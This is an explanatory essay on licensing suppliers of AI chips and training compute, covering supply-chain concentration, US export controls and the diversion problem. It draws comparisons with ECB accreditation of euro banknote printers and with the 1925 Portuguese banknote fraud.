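# Licensing the suppliers of AI chips and training compute as a form of assurance

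## Why license the supplier, and what the licence is meant to assure

Supplier licensing allows only firms that an authority has approved to make a product or provide a service. Central banks apply it to banknote printing, and states apply it to banking. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, applied a form of it to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, created a list of approved chip designers and packagers. Some researchers would go further and license chip production worldwide.

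Licensing a supplier is meant to provide assurance. Assurance is the justified confidence that someone can have in a stated property of a product, firm or activity without checking it directly. A shopkeeper who accepts a twenty-euro note, for example, relies on someone else having inspected the printing works. The shopkeeper's confidence is justified only to the extent that the inspection was sound and the printer has behaved properly since.

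### What outsiders can see

Rules on powerful AI models often start from training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip that analysts use as a unit of account, performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that rate would reach the EU threshold in about a month:

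10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days.

Regulators rely on developers to report how much compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm the reported compute, or to confirm that a developer had declared all its relevant training runs.

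Working backwards from the hardware is not much easier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, says sellers do not publish exact sales for most chip types. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* models the computing capacity of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave a "best guess" that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, when cumulative world sales were about 20 million.

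Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used the same organisation's data to tie 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Only 15% were in facilities that anyone had publicly identified. The 15% figure comes from a survey of large sites, so a determined search would find more chips, but probably not those in small facilities. One satellite-image classifier that they cite found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed every smaller one. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside.

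An authority that cannot find the chips where they are running can still look at the much smaller number of companies that supply them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by nineteen researchers in 2024, makes the best-known version of this case. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, the report argues that large-scale compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is highly concentrated. Some steps in that chain have one to three manufacturers, which the report compares with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

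### From designer to data centre

Companies that design chips usually own no factories. Among the firms counted in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google shipped about a third as much, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped much less.

The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan. One market researcher put its share of the world contract market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (reported in Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), and another put it at 75% in the third quarter (reported in Lahiri, *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). Both figures include cheap chips for cars and televisions. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced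 processes that AI chips need. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI estimates that memory, now the most expensive part of the chip, rose from 52% to 63% of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025.

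A packager then joins the processor and memory into one unit and tests it. Most frontier chips use TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, and TSMC essentially controls the capacity for it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. So an authority that vets the foundry and the packager separately will often vet the same company twice.

Packaging and memory are also more specific to AI than chip fabrication is. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Phones and laptops took much of the rest of that output. A licensing check at the foundry would therefore have to separate AI chips from a much larger flow of other advanced chips, whereas nearly every chip that reaches a CoWoS line or uses high-bandwidth memory is an AI chip.

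The supply chain widens after packaging. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips on boards, build them into racks and sell them, directly or through resellers. There are few public estimates of how concentrated this stage is. One indication is that four or five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures collected by Epoch AI. Chips sold to its other customers are the most likely to change hands more than once.

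Finally, the servers go into data centres, whose operators use the computing power themselves or rent it out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Opinions differ on whether chip manufacturing will stay concentrated. Ansari argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls workable is closing, and that the technical tools may arrive too late. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. The 2026 market figures support their view so far, since TSMC's share is still rising. But concentration only helps control new chips. A licensing scheme introduced now would not cover the roughly 20 million already sold, which an authority would have to find by other means.

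### Four things an authority can license

Discussions of "chip licensing" run together several arrangements that work differently. They differ in what the authority approves.

| Object of the licence | Question the authority asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Is this firm fit to make the product or provide the service? | The US list of approved chip designers and packagers |
| The buyer | Is this customer fit to receive it? | The US "validated end user" programme |
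| The model developer | Is this firm fit to train models above a given size? | Proposals for developer licences |
| The single transaction | May this shipment, or this training run, go ahead? | An export licence; approval before a training run |

Developer licences exist mainly in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international agreements. Two would license developers, and both set the threshold for regulation at 10^25 FLOP. Four would have an authority approve training runs in advance.

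Approval of a supplier or a buyer is a standing permission, so the authority's work grows with the number of firms rather than the number of chips. However, the authority assesses only the firm's general fitness and does not review individual sales. With a transaction licence, an official reviews who is buying what and must do so again for each new sale.

US rules now combine controls on the transaction, the buyer and the supplier. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule that BIS issued in November 2026. The rule controls transactions by requiring a licence to ship certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It tests the buyer by waiving that requirement if the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. It also requires a licence to export or transfer certain chips to any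 destination if they were made for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, so the need for a licence in that case depends on the supplier's standing.

These licences cover exports rather than production. An export licence permits the holder to send a specified item across a border, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A production licence would make it an offence to manufacture the chip without approval. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before the November rule the US required licences for shipments of advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries wherever they were buying. A US company that buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, and TSMC needs no US permit to run a production line. Export controls may still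 affect production, because BIS can make a chip hard to sell and a foundry has little reason to make chips it cannot deliver. But that effect is indirect and ends where US jurisdiction ends. Huawei has been on the US trade blacklist since 2019, yet by Voronoi's count it shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025.

### The parts of a supplier gate

A list of approved names does not control access by itself. Outsiders have grounds for trusting a supplier only if five things are in place.

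1. Checks on entry. The authority looks at who owns the firm, where it works, how it makes the product and how it guards its sites. Formal approval after such checks is accreditation.

2. Rules of conduct. These bind the firm after it has entered, and for AI chips they mostly concern customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps by which a supplier establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve that before it ships.

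3. A way to recognise licensed output. Without one, a buyer cannot tell a licensed firm's product from anyone else's, and the licence protects nobody. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, as a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk pointed out, and its author proposed a registry that would match each number to an owner. Another method is attestation, a signed statement of fact that a firm makes about its product or that a chip makes about itself. Either one helps the person who has the chip, or its records, to hand. Most of the people who worry about a powerful model will only ever see the model.

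4. Inspection. Entry checks go out of date, and somebody has to return. The proposals are uneven here: of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, seven include a registry of chip locations and only three include inspections of chip factories. For equipment that inspectors cannot watch all the time, Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspection, because nobody can promise hardware that a state could never tamper with.

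5. Loss of the licence. The threat has to be believable, and this is where concentration turns from a help into a difficulty. BIS could strike off a small packager with little disturbance. No authority could strike off TSMC without stopping most of the world's production of AI chips, and TSMC knows this as well as the authority does. For the largest suppliers, fines or limits on particular customers are likely to be the real sanctions.

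### Three claims that a gate may support

A licence shows only that a firm passed the licensing checks. People who rely on it also want to know something about the firm's product, and they may want to draw any of three conclusions.

The most modest claim is that the product is genuine, meaning that the named firm made it and it has the stated properties. For AI chips, the property that matters in law is often speed. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. This claim is settled at manufacture and remains true until somebody alters the chip.

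A stronger claim is that the product went to a permitted buyer, but every resale puts that claim in doubt again. Diversion, in which a lawfully sold product passes to a buyer or use that the rules forbid, can happen several steps after a supplier has done all its checks honestly. Ansari observes that export controls assume an ability to verify buyers and uses after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

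The strongest claim is that the product is used in a permitted way. A permitted buyer can follow every ownership rule and still rent remote access to someone who would not have been allowed to buy the chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

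The November 2026 rule addresses this gap. It requires a licence where an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, which would draw under one megawatt. Satellite detection weakens below ten megawatts, so BIS is unlikely to spot a breach from outside, and the rule depends heavily on what data centre operators learn and record about their customers. Because the use can change long after delivery, the rule also covers chips already installed, whose owner must seek authorisation if a restricted company becomes a customer.

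Firms in the supply chain differ in how well they can support these claims. A foundry or packager can vouch for what a chip is but knows little about where it will be in two years. A server seller knows the first customer. Only the data centre operator is present while the chip runs, and it may not know what a customer is training even if it sees the customer's chip-hours and power draw.

The accreditation of euro banknote printers is the first case to test the three claims against, because it is a well-developed and long-running system. The second is the Portuguese fraud of 1925, in which a genuine printer filled a forged order. The third is finance, where banks, auditors and rating agencies vouch for clients rather than objects. The AI cases then follow the supply chain from the US list of approved designers and packagers to cloud operators and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company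 suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Proposals for worldwide production licences come last because no state has tried them yet.

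## Euro banknotes: how printers and their suppliers are accredited

A central bank can own its printing works or buy notes from outside firms. Of the 30 central banks that answered a 2023 survey, 23 outsourced their printing, according to Central Banking's *Central banks tend to outsource banknote printing*. The contract with an outside printer sets the number of notes, the price and the technical specification, and the bank can sue if the printer does not meet these terms.

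### Why a contract is not enough

A specification protects the buyer only if the evidence that the supplier met it is sound. In 2010 the British printer De La Rue announced that some employees had falsified test certificates for paper from its Hampshire plant (Central Banking, *De La Rue says staff falsified banknote tests*). The certificates had gone to a limited number of customers, whom De La Rue did not name. The company maintained that the paper's physical security and security features were unaffected (press reports collected by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society). Even so, observers thought that a faulty batch had damaged its relationship with the Reserve Bank of India (Central Banking, *Bidder calls on De La Rue to reveal details of RBI relationship*).

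Theft is even harder for a buyer to detect. An employee of the printer can take spare sheets home while the central bank still receives every note it ordered, all to specification. The printer would discover the loss only by reconciling the sheets that went into production with the notes and waste that came out.

The euro has a further difficulty because many buyers share one currency. The European Central Bank's *Banknotes and coins production* explains that each national central bank in the euro area is responsible for part of the yearly production and pays for it. Novinite's *Bulgaria to Join Euro Banknote Production from January 2026* put the network at 11 printing works. A note printed for one central bank circulates in every euro country, so a careless buyer puts the others at risk, and they have no contract with its printer. The printer also buys paper and ink from other firms. Mitchell's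 *A Tale of Two Currencies* puts the notes required for 2026 at just under 1.95 billion, with a face value of €56 billion.

For these reasons the European Central Bank (ECB) approves the manufacturers itself and leaves ordering to the national central banks. Decision ECB/2020/24 (European Central Bank, 2020) sets out the current procedure, and *Decisión (UE) 2022/2063 del Banco Central Europeo* (European Central Bank, 2022) amended it.

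### What needs accreditation

The 2020 decision covers much more than printing. It defines a class of "euro secure items", whose loss, theft or unauthorised publication could damage trust in the currency. The class includes:

- finished and partly printed notes
- finished and partly finished banknote paper
- the thread and foil that go into the paper
- security inks, pigments and sensors
- notes still under development

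A firm needs accreditation to make, process, store, analyse or destroy any of these, or to turn a design into printing plates. Companies that only transport or destroy secure items fall outside the scheme. The definitions can be very detailed. For example, a printer that adjusts the shade or drying of a bought ink does not count as an ink producer if the additions stay below 12% of the ink's original weight.

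Each accreditation applies to one legal entity, one site and one activity. A company that prints euro notes at one plant cannot move the work to another until the ECB has assessed the second plant.

The decision also restricts an accredited firm's customers. The firm may supply euro items only to fill an order from the ECB, the national central bank responsible for the order, or another accredited firm that needs them for its own euro work. The ECB's Governing Council can add the central bank of a country about to join the euro, and any other supply needs the ECB's authorisation. The published rules do not specify how a printer should confirm that an order really comes from a permitted customer. A group of fraudsters exploited the same weakness in Portugal in 1925.

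The scheme therefore addresses two of the three claims a gate may support: that the product is genuine, and that it went to a permitted buyer. The third, that it is put to a permitted use, hardly applies, because anyone may spend a note once a central bank has issued it.

### Who may apply

A printing works must be in the European Union. Makers of paper, ink and other inputs may also be in a European Free Trade Association country, such as Switzerland or Norway. The ECB can grant exemptions from both rules. If a company outside these countries controls the applicant, the ECB considers EU sanctions and international agreements before it decides.

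The site must hold certificates from an independent certification body for three international management standards: ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO 45001 for health and safety at work. These show that the firm has a working management system, but they do not certify the paper itself. Since 2022 the applicant has also had to be solvent.

Under the ethical requirements, neither the firm nor whoever controls it may have a final conviction for corruption, fraud, money laundering, terrorism, human trafficking or participation in a criminal organisation. The 2020 text barred applicants for five years after a conviction. The 2022 amendment bars new applicants only if the conduct itself took place in the five years before the application. This matters because corruption cases are slow. A firm that paid a bribe in 2019, was convicted in 2025 and applied in 2026 would have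 failed the old test but would pass the new one. For firms already accredited when the amendment took effect, misconduct since November 2017 counts.

The amendment also changed who vouches for a firm's good conduct. Under the 2020 text, an independent auditor would have certified each year that the firm had an anti-corruption programme and had behaved properly, but that version never took effect because the ECB replaced it on the day it was due to start. Now the auditor's statement, or a certificate, covers only the programme, and the firm's own legal representative signs the declaration about its conduct. The ECB therefore relies largely on the manufacturer's word about its conduct, although a false declaration is itself a breach and the firm must report any investigation it knows it is under.

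### From application to approval

The procedure runs in five steps.

1. The firm sends a written request with the address of the site, a description of the activity, its controlling entities and subcontractors, its certificates and signed declarations. It must also explain what the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area) would gain.
2. The ECB checks the documents. It can refuse at once if the proposed activity would harm the integrity or the supply chain of the notes.
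3. If the papers are in order, the ECB releases its detailed technical requirements, which are confidential. The European Central Bank's *FAQ on the accreditation procedures for manufacturers of euro items* (2023) adds that some applicants must first pass a security inspection. The firm then answers questionnaires on how it would comply.
4. The ECB assesses security first and the other requirements afterwards. Inspectors visit the site for security and quality, and judge environmental and health and safety compliance from documents.
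5. The ECB grants accreditation and the firm gives notice before it begins work, so that inspectors can watch real production.

Accreditation allows a firm to tender for euro work but does not guarantee that it will win any. Accreditation never expires, so the ECB depends on inspections and reporting to learn when a firm has changed.

### Inspections and duties to report

Sites that handle secure items normally get one unannounced security inspection a year. Quality inspections take place every two years, by appointment, because the inspectors need to see the machines running. According to the European Central Bank (ECB), the teams usually have two to four people from the ECB and the national central banks. Manufacturers regularly submit their production schedules, so inspectors can time an unannounced visit for a day when euro work is under way. Inspectors may enter any part of the site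 and see any document they consider relevant, and refusing them counts as a breach.

Between visits, the firm must report any discrepancy in the quantity of secure items. It needs the ECB's written consent before it changes its ownership, reorganises the relevant business, brings in a subcontractor or alters anything on site that may affect compliance. It must also notify the ECB if it loses a certificate or has done no euro work for 36 months.

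When something goes wrong, the ECB can choose among several measures under the European Central Bank decision.

| Measure | When the ECB can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | A major breach could lead to loss, theft or a leak of information | The activity halts until the ECB agrees that it may restart |
| Warning | A major breach, a pattern of breaches, or failure to correct one properly and in time | The firm gets a deadline |
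| Suspension | The firm ignores a stop or misses the deadline in a warning | The firm may not accept new orders |
| Revocation | The firm ignores a suspension, or the breach is serious enough | The firm may not reapply for at least a year, and the ECB can make it destroy or hand over its secure items |
| Fine | The firm fails to notice, report or explain a discrepancy in notes or paper | Up to €500,000 |

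Some events oblige the ECB to revoke. One is a change of ownership that could give a new party access to confidential information.

The ECB could probably withdraw a printer's accreditation without running short of notes, at least for now. The number of notes required fell from 3.4 billion in 2025 to just under 1.95 billion in 2026, so there should be spare printing capacity. A specialised supplier of foil or thread may be harder to replace.

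Published penalties so far are small. The European Central Bank's *Imposition of a sanction on an accredited manufacturer* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the ECB fined a paper maker €91,200 and €72,600 for discrepancies the firm had not noticed. In a later notice with the same title, the ECB announced a fine of €31,831 for discrepancies in notes and paper, and treated the manufacturer's record of similar breaches as an aggravating factor. The March fines were the first under the banknote rules to appear in the ECB's public list of penalties, *Sankce ukládané ECB*, which goes back to June 2023.

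The fines do not show how much went missing, because the ECB starts from the face value of the missing notes, or of the notes that could have been printed on the missing paper, and can then set a different amount. If the ECB had set the largest fine, €91,200, at exactly face value, it would correspond to 1,824 fifty-euro notes. Accreditation does not prevent every lapse, since an accredited firm failed to keep an accurate count. The ECB 
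found the discrepancy and fined the firm, which suggests that the controls work to some degree, but outsiders cannot tell how many discrepancies go undetected.

Outsiders also cannot learn which firms these were. The ECB withheld the names, saying that publication would endanger the security of the notes, and only central banks and accredited manufacturers can consult its register. A shopkeeper therefore has no list of approved printers to check and has to trust that the ECB has run the scheme properly.

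### Checks on the note itself

A shopkeeper can check the note itself. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Quick test* describes some features of the current "Europa" series: the paper feels firm, raised lines run along the left and right edges of the front, and a window in the hologram becomes transparent when held against the light, showing a portrait of Europa. Banque de France (2026) and its Austrian and Portuguese counterparts expect cash to remain central to monetary sovereignty, so these features will have to work for a long time.

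Roos (2013), in a presentation on the new series, distinguished "level 1" features for the public from level 2 and level 3 features, which machines at central banks and companies read. The Eurosystem tests such machines, and EU rules govern how professional cash handlers check notes for authenticity and wear. In one dispute under these rules, the Bank of Lithuania issued an order to the cash handler Brink's Lithuania about the tolerance level of its machines (court opinion, published by vLex).

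Banknotes need both accreditation and security features. If an employee stole a thousand finished notes from an accredited works, shopkeepers and machines would accept them, because they would have the right paper, ink and hologram. Only controls at the works can prevent or reveal such a theft. Inspectors never visit a counterfeiter with a good colour printer, because he does not apply for accreditation, so only an examination of his notes will expose him.

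Banknote security features are useful only while counterfeiters cannot get the materials. Thread and foil go into the paper before printing, so a thief with finished banknote paper would already have several of the features that the public looks for. This is why the ECB treats the paper as a secure item and can fine a mill for missing paper, based on the value of the notes it could have been used to make.

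### What the counterfeit figures can show

Authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That was 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the launch of the euro. The rate was between 51 and 62 from 2003 to 2008, peaked at 64 in 2009 and fell to 12 in 2021, according to Delano's *554 000 counterfeit euro banknotes found in 2024* (2025).

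Most of the fakes had no security features or very poor imitations of them. This is weak evidence that the scheme keeps genuine paper and foil from counterfeiters, because most counterfeiters may be amateurs who would never have tried to obtain them.

The trend is even harder to attribute to accreditation. All euro notes come from accredited firms, so there is no comparison group. Over the same years, the ECB introduced new features one denomination at a time, and it linked the exceptionally low counterfeit numbers after 2020 to the pandemic. Counterfeiting can also change a lot while the accreditation rules stay the same. In Germany, the Bundesbank withdrew 4.3% fewer counterfeit notes in the first half of 2026, yet the number of fake €100 notes rose by 61%, according to Central Banking's *Germany sees surge in €100 fakes amid overall counterfeit decline* (2026).

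The denominator is also a problem because it includes notes that people don't spend. About 30.5 billion notes were in circulation in 2024, and Mitchell thinks it likely that people hold a growing number as savings. If half of all notes were held as savings, the 2025 rate among the notes that people spend would be about 28 per million instead of 14.

Most importantly, the statistics count only fakes. Accreditation exists to prevent the theft of genuine notes from a printing works, and a stolen note would pass every check and never be counted. The quantity discrepancies behind the 2026 fines are closer to a direct measure of this failure, but the ECB does not publish how many notes or sheets they involved.

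### The wider banknote trade

Outside the euro area, each central bank makes its own arrangements with a small group of suppliers. The Global Treasurer's *Fiduciary industry put to the test by central banks* named four main producers in early 2021: Giesecke & Devrient of Germany, Oberthur Fiduciaire of France, Crane of the United States and De La Rue. It charged that banknote printers had until then mostly certified themselves. Printers gave customers information about sites, transport and raw materials when they bid for a contract, but vouched for their own quality. Mark Goldenberg, whom the article presented as an expert on the industry, questioned whether an industry that regulates itself is truly regulated.

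The article described the danger that a printer could move production to a cheaper country after signing the contract, without telling the customer. Euro accreditation guards against this because it applies only to a specific site. The article's other examples are weaker evidence against printers. Liberia's government reported in 2018 that $104 million in new notes had disappeared, but the notes had reportedly already passed through the country's main port and airport, so better supervision of the printing works would not have helped.

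The industry's traditional defence is that only the printers can monitor such specialised work, but some firms have also accepted outside checks. According to The Global Treasurer, Giesecke & Devrient and Oberthur were certified under ISO 37001, the international standard for anti-bribery systems, while Crane and De La Rue were not. The article also quoted a general statement by Oberthur that its sites met international high-security standards. It rated these two firms' anti-corruption record as the best but gave no figures to support this. An anti-bribery certificate would not necessarily have exposed the falsified paper tests in Hampshire.

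The industry has a collective scheme, the Banknote Ethics Initiative, and the ECB accepts the initiative's principles as one possible basis for a manufacturer's compliance programme. Since 2022 the compliance programme has also had to cover similar work outside the accredited site. A company that prints euro notes in one plant and another country's currency in a second must therefore apply the programme in both. This gives the ECB some influence over business it does not inspect.

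Some central banks prefer to own their suppliers. In March 2026 the Banque de France announced that it would buy stakes in the printing works of the Austrian and Portuguese central banks, arguing that adequate control over the industrial chain was essential. State-owned printing works still need accreditation, and the European Central Bank (ECB) still inspects them. But if a national central bank runs a printing works as part of itself, or controls it as closely as its own departments, the ECB allows the bank's internal audit department to serve as the "independent auditor" of the compliance programme.

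## The Portuguese banknote fraud of 1925: a genuine printer and a forged order

In 1925 a group of fraudsters obtained 580,000 Portuguese banknotes from Waterlow & Sons, a London firm that printed notes for the Banco de Portugal, the country's central bank. Waterlow printed the notes from the bank's own plates on the usual paper, but the bank had not ordered them. Waterlow had accepted a forged order, so the fraudsters did not need to break into the printing works or corrupt anyone there.

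### The plan

Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman who had already forged an engineering degree, worked out the scheme in 1924 while in prison for embezzlement. The Banco de Portugal was a private company with the sole right to issue notes in Portugal, and another bank held that right in the colonies. According to *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, by the coin and note dealer Spink, Reis found that the Banco de Portugal kept incomplete registers of its notes. Wigan (2004), in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, adds that no department was responsible for preventing duplicate serial numbers, and that the bank had already issued far more notes than the law allowed.

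The bank was also an attractive target because only it could take legal action against people who counterfeited its notes, and anyone could buy its shares. Reis planned to print money and spend some of it on a controlling stake, which would let him decide whether the bank took action against him.

### How the order passed

Reis forged two contracts. In one, the government of Angola, then a Portuguese colony, let him issue banknotes there in return for arranging a loan of about £1 million. In the other, the Banco de Portugal authorised Angola to have the notes made. He had the papers notarised and then authenticated by the British, French and German consulates. Notaries and consulates normally confirm a signature or a seal, and none of them asked the bank whether it had authorised the notes.

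Reis never met the printer. His partner Karel Marang, a Dutch businessman, first approached the Dutch printing firm Enschedé, which declined the work but gave him a letter of introduction to Waterlow. According to San José State University's account, the letter made it look as though Enschedé believed in the contract. Marang also carried a document from the Portuguese minister in the Netherlands, whose brother was one of the conspirators.

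On 4 December 1924 Marang called on the chairman, Sir William Waterlow, and showed him the notes he wanted copied. Sir William replied that his firm had not printed those but had printed the 500-escudo note with a portrait of Vasco da Gama. He said he could go ahead if the contract specified that note. The Banco de Portugal had ordered 600,000 of them in 1922, and his firm still had the plates.

Sir William realised that he needed the bank's permission to use its plates. Marang told him that only a few people at the bank knew of the plan, because others there and at the colonial bank would oppose it, and that all letters should therefore go through Marang himself. Sir William agreed. Marang later produced a letter, supposedly from the bank's governor but written by Reis, which read "you may accept the order from Mr Marang". Sir William had the documents translated and authenticated by a notary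 in the City of London, and signed the printing contract on 6 January 1925.

Sir William had a better source of information in Henry Romer, the firm's representative in Lisbon, who objected several times that the Banco de Portugal had no right to issue notes for the colonies. Romer was correct, and his objection should have stopped the order. But in Marang's story, any infringement of another bank's rights was a reason to keep the plan secret. Sir William dismissed the warnings and did not tell his fellow directors about the contract.

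Waterlow tried to contact the bank directly only once, by letter. According to *A Colossal Fraud*, a 1939 newspaper account in Papers Past, the bank never received the letter and Waterlow got a forged reply. The account's explanation, that the conspirators intercepted the letter, is an assumption. A visit to the governor by Romer, who worked in the same city, would have been much harder to intercept.

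### How many notes, and how they circulated

Waterlow delivered 200,000 notes in February and March 1925 and another 380,000 between August and November. Together they had a face value of 290 million escudos, or about £3 million at the rate of 96 escudos to the pound that the English courts used. The printer charged £1,500 for the first batch, whose face value was about £1 million.

Reis had to tell Waterlow which serial numbers to print, and he worked them out from notes in circulation. In the first order, he mistakenly included nine number prefixes that the bank had never issued, so he held back 90,000 notes for fear that the bank would notice. The rest duplicated the numbers on genuine notes. When Sir William realised that the second order repeated the bank's numbering exactly, he received another forged letter saying that this was intended. Marang had also promised that his group would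 overprint the notes with the word "Angola", which would have distinguished them from the bank's own notes.

Middlemen took the notes to Lisbon and Porto and used them to buy foreign currency on the black market. They also paid notes into suburban bank branches and withdrew other notes from the same banks' head offices. Rumours of forgery started almost at once. One bank manager sent a suspicious note to the Banco de Portugal, which replied that it was genuine. In May the Banco de Portugal assured the public that there were no forgeries.

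In June 1925 the authorities licensed Reis's own bank, the Banco Angola e Metrópole. It needed capital of at least 20 million escudos, which Reis could easily find. The bank gave him a respectable way to spend the notes and to buy shares in the Banco de Portugal. He needed at least 45,000 shares for control and had about 10,000 by early November.

### Discovery

From 23 November the newspaper *O Século* asked how the new bank could make enormous loans without taking deposits, and suspected that German money was behind it. Meanwhile a teller at a Porto moneychanger noticed that brand-new notes were arriving out of numerical order. Reis had told his partners to shuffle them, thinking this would look less suspicious. The teller went to the Banco de Portugal, which called the police.

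Over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, a team led by the governor searched the stocks of new notes in Porto and found four pairs of notes with matching serial numbers. Police arrested Reis on a ship returning from Angola. The bank could not tell which note in each pair was its own, so it recalled the whole Vasco da Gama issue and exchanged every note people brought in. By 16 December it had taken in 715,577 notes, although it had issued only 600,000.

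The final count of unauthorised notes was 209,718. Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of the final judgment, has 207,706, but the larger figure is the one that fits the damages:

209,718 × 500 escudos ÷ 96 = £1,092,281

Police seized most of the remaining notes, including about 85,000 in the Lisbon apartment of the Venezuelan minister, who had used his diplomatic status to bring in later shipments.

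Wigan estimates that the money Reis got into circulation equaled 0.88% of Portugal's GDP for 1925 and 5.9% of its cash and bank reserves. BHS Portugal's *The Portuguese Banknote Scandal* gives a higher share, 16.5% of the banknotes in circulation, which is plausible only if it counts all 580,000 notes printed. Wigan thinks the scandal did more damage politically than through inflation. He argues that it destroyed confidence in the Portuguese republic, which fell to a military coup in May 1926, but he accepts that nobody can model what would have happened without the scandal.

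### Banco de Portugal v Waterlow & Sons

The bank sued Waterlow in London in 1928. It complained that the printer had relied on forged papers, failed to check Marang's authority, ignored Romer and repeated serial numbers. According to a 1932 press report, Papers Past's *False Bank Notes*, the trial judge, Mr Justice Wright, held that the firm had not taken the care that banknote printing requires. He also stressed that nobody could question the firm's honesty.

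By the time the case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, it no longer mattered whether Waterlow had been honest and careful. The firm admitted that it had broken an implied (unwritten but binding) term of its contract, which forbade it to print the bank's notes without the bank's authority. The duty was absolute, so a printer that took every reasonable precaution and was still deceived would also have broken it.

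The bank and Waterlow disputed how much the bank had lost. Portugal had left the gold standard in 1891, so anyone who presented a banknote to the bank could demand only other banknotes. Waterlow argued that the bank had therefore lost only the cost of printing replacements, about £9,000. Waterlow paid £10,000 into court on that basis, according to Papers Past.

| Court | Damages | Main reasoning |
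|---|---|---|
| High Court, 1931 | £569,421 | The bank lost the face value of the notes, less what it had recovered and a deduction for failing to limit its loss |
| Court of Appeal | £300,000 | The bank should have stopped exchanging bad notes once it could recognise them |
| House of Lords, 1932 | £610,392 | The bank lost the full face value and acted reasonably in exchanging notes until 26 December |

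The Lords divided three to two. For the majority, a banknote was a unit of purchasing power backed by the bank's assets. When the bank issued a note in ordinary business, it got something of equal value in return, such as a loan or foreign currency. When it gave a good note for one of Reis's, it took on the same liability and got waste paper. The majority calculated the loss as the face value plus printing costs, minus the money recovered from the conspirators' bank:

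£1,092,281 + £6,541 − £488,430 = £610,392

The two dissenting judges would have awarded only £8,922 for the cost of printing, and Lord Justice Scrutton had taken a similar view in the Court of Appeal. They reasoned that a bank that does not have to redeem its notes in gold can replace the note it gave away by printing another and use that one to make the loan. This argument has some force against a bank that had in practice ignored its legal limit on issuing notes.

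The judges also differed on how long the bank could go on exchanging notes at the printer's expense. Waterlow's experts had gone to Lisbon and shown the bank how to tell the two printings apart, so it could have started refusing bad notes before the deadline. The majority thought refusing them would have destroyed confidence in the currency. Lord Macmillan added that a firm which causes an emergency is badly placed to criticise how its victim handled it.

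Sir Cecil Kisch, who wrote a book about the case, thought that most of the money recovered was pure gain to the bank or the state, because the public had borne the real loss through higher prices. If he was right, the damages went to the bank, which had a contract with the printer, and the public got nothing, though they had unknowingly relied on the printer too.

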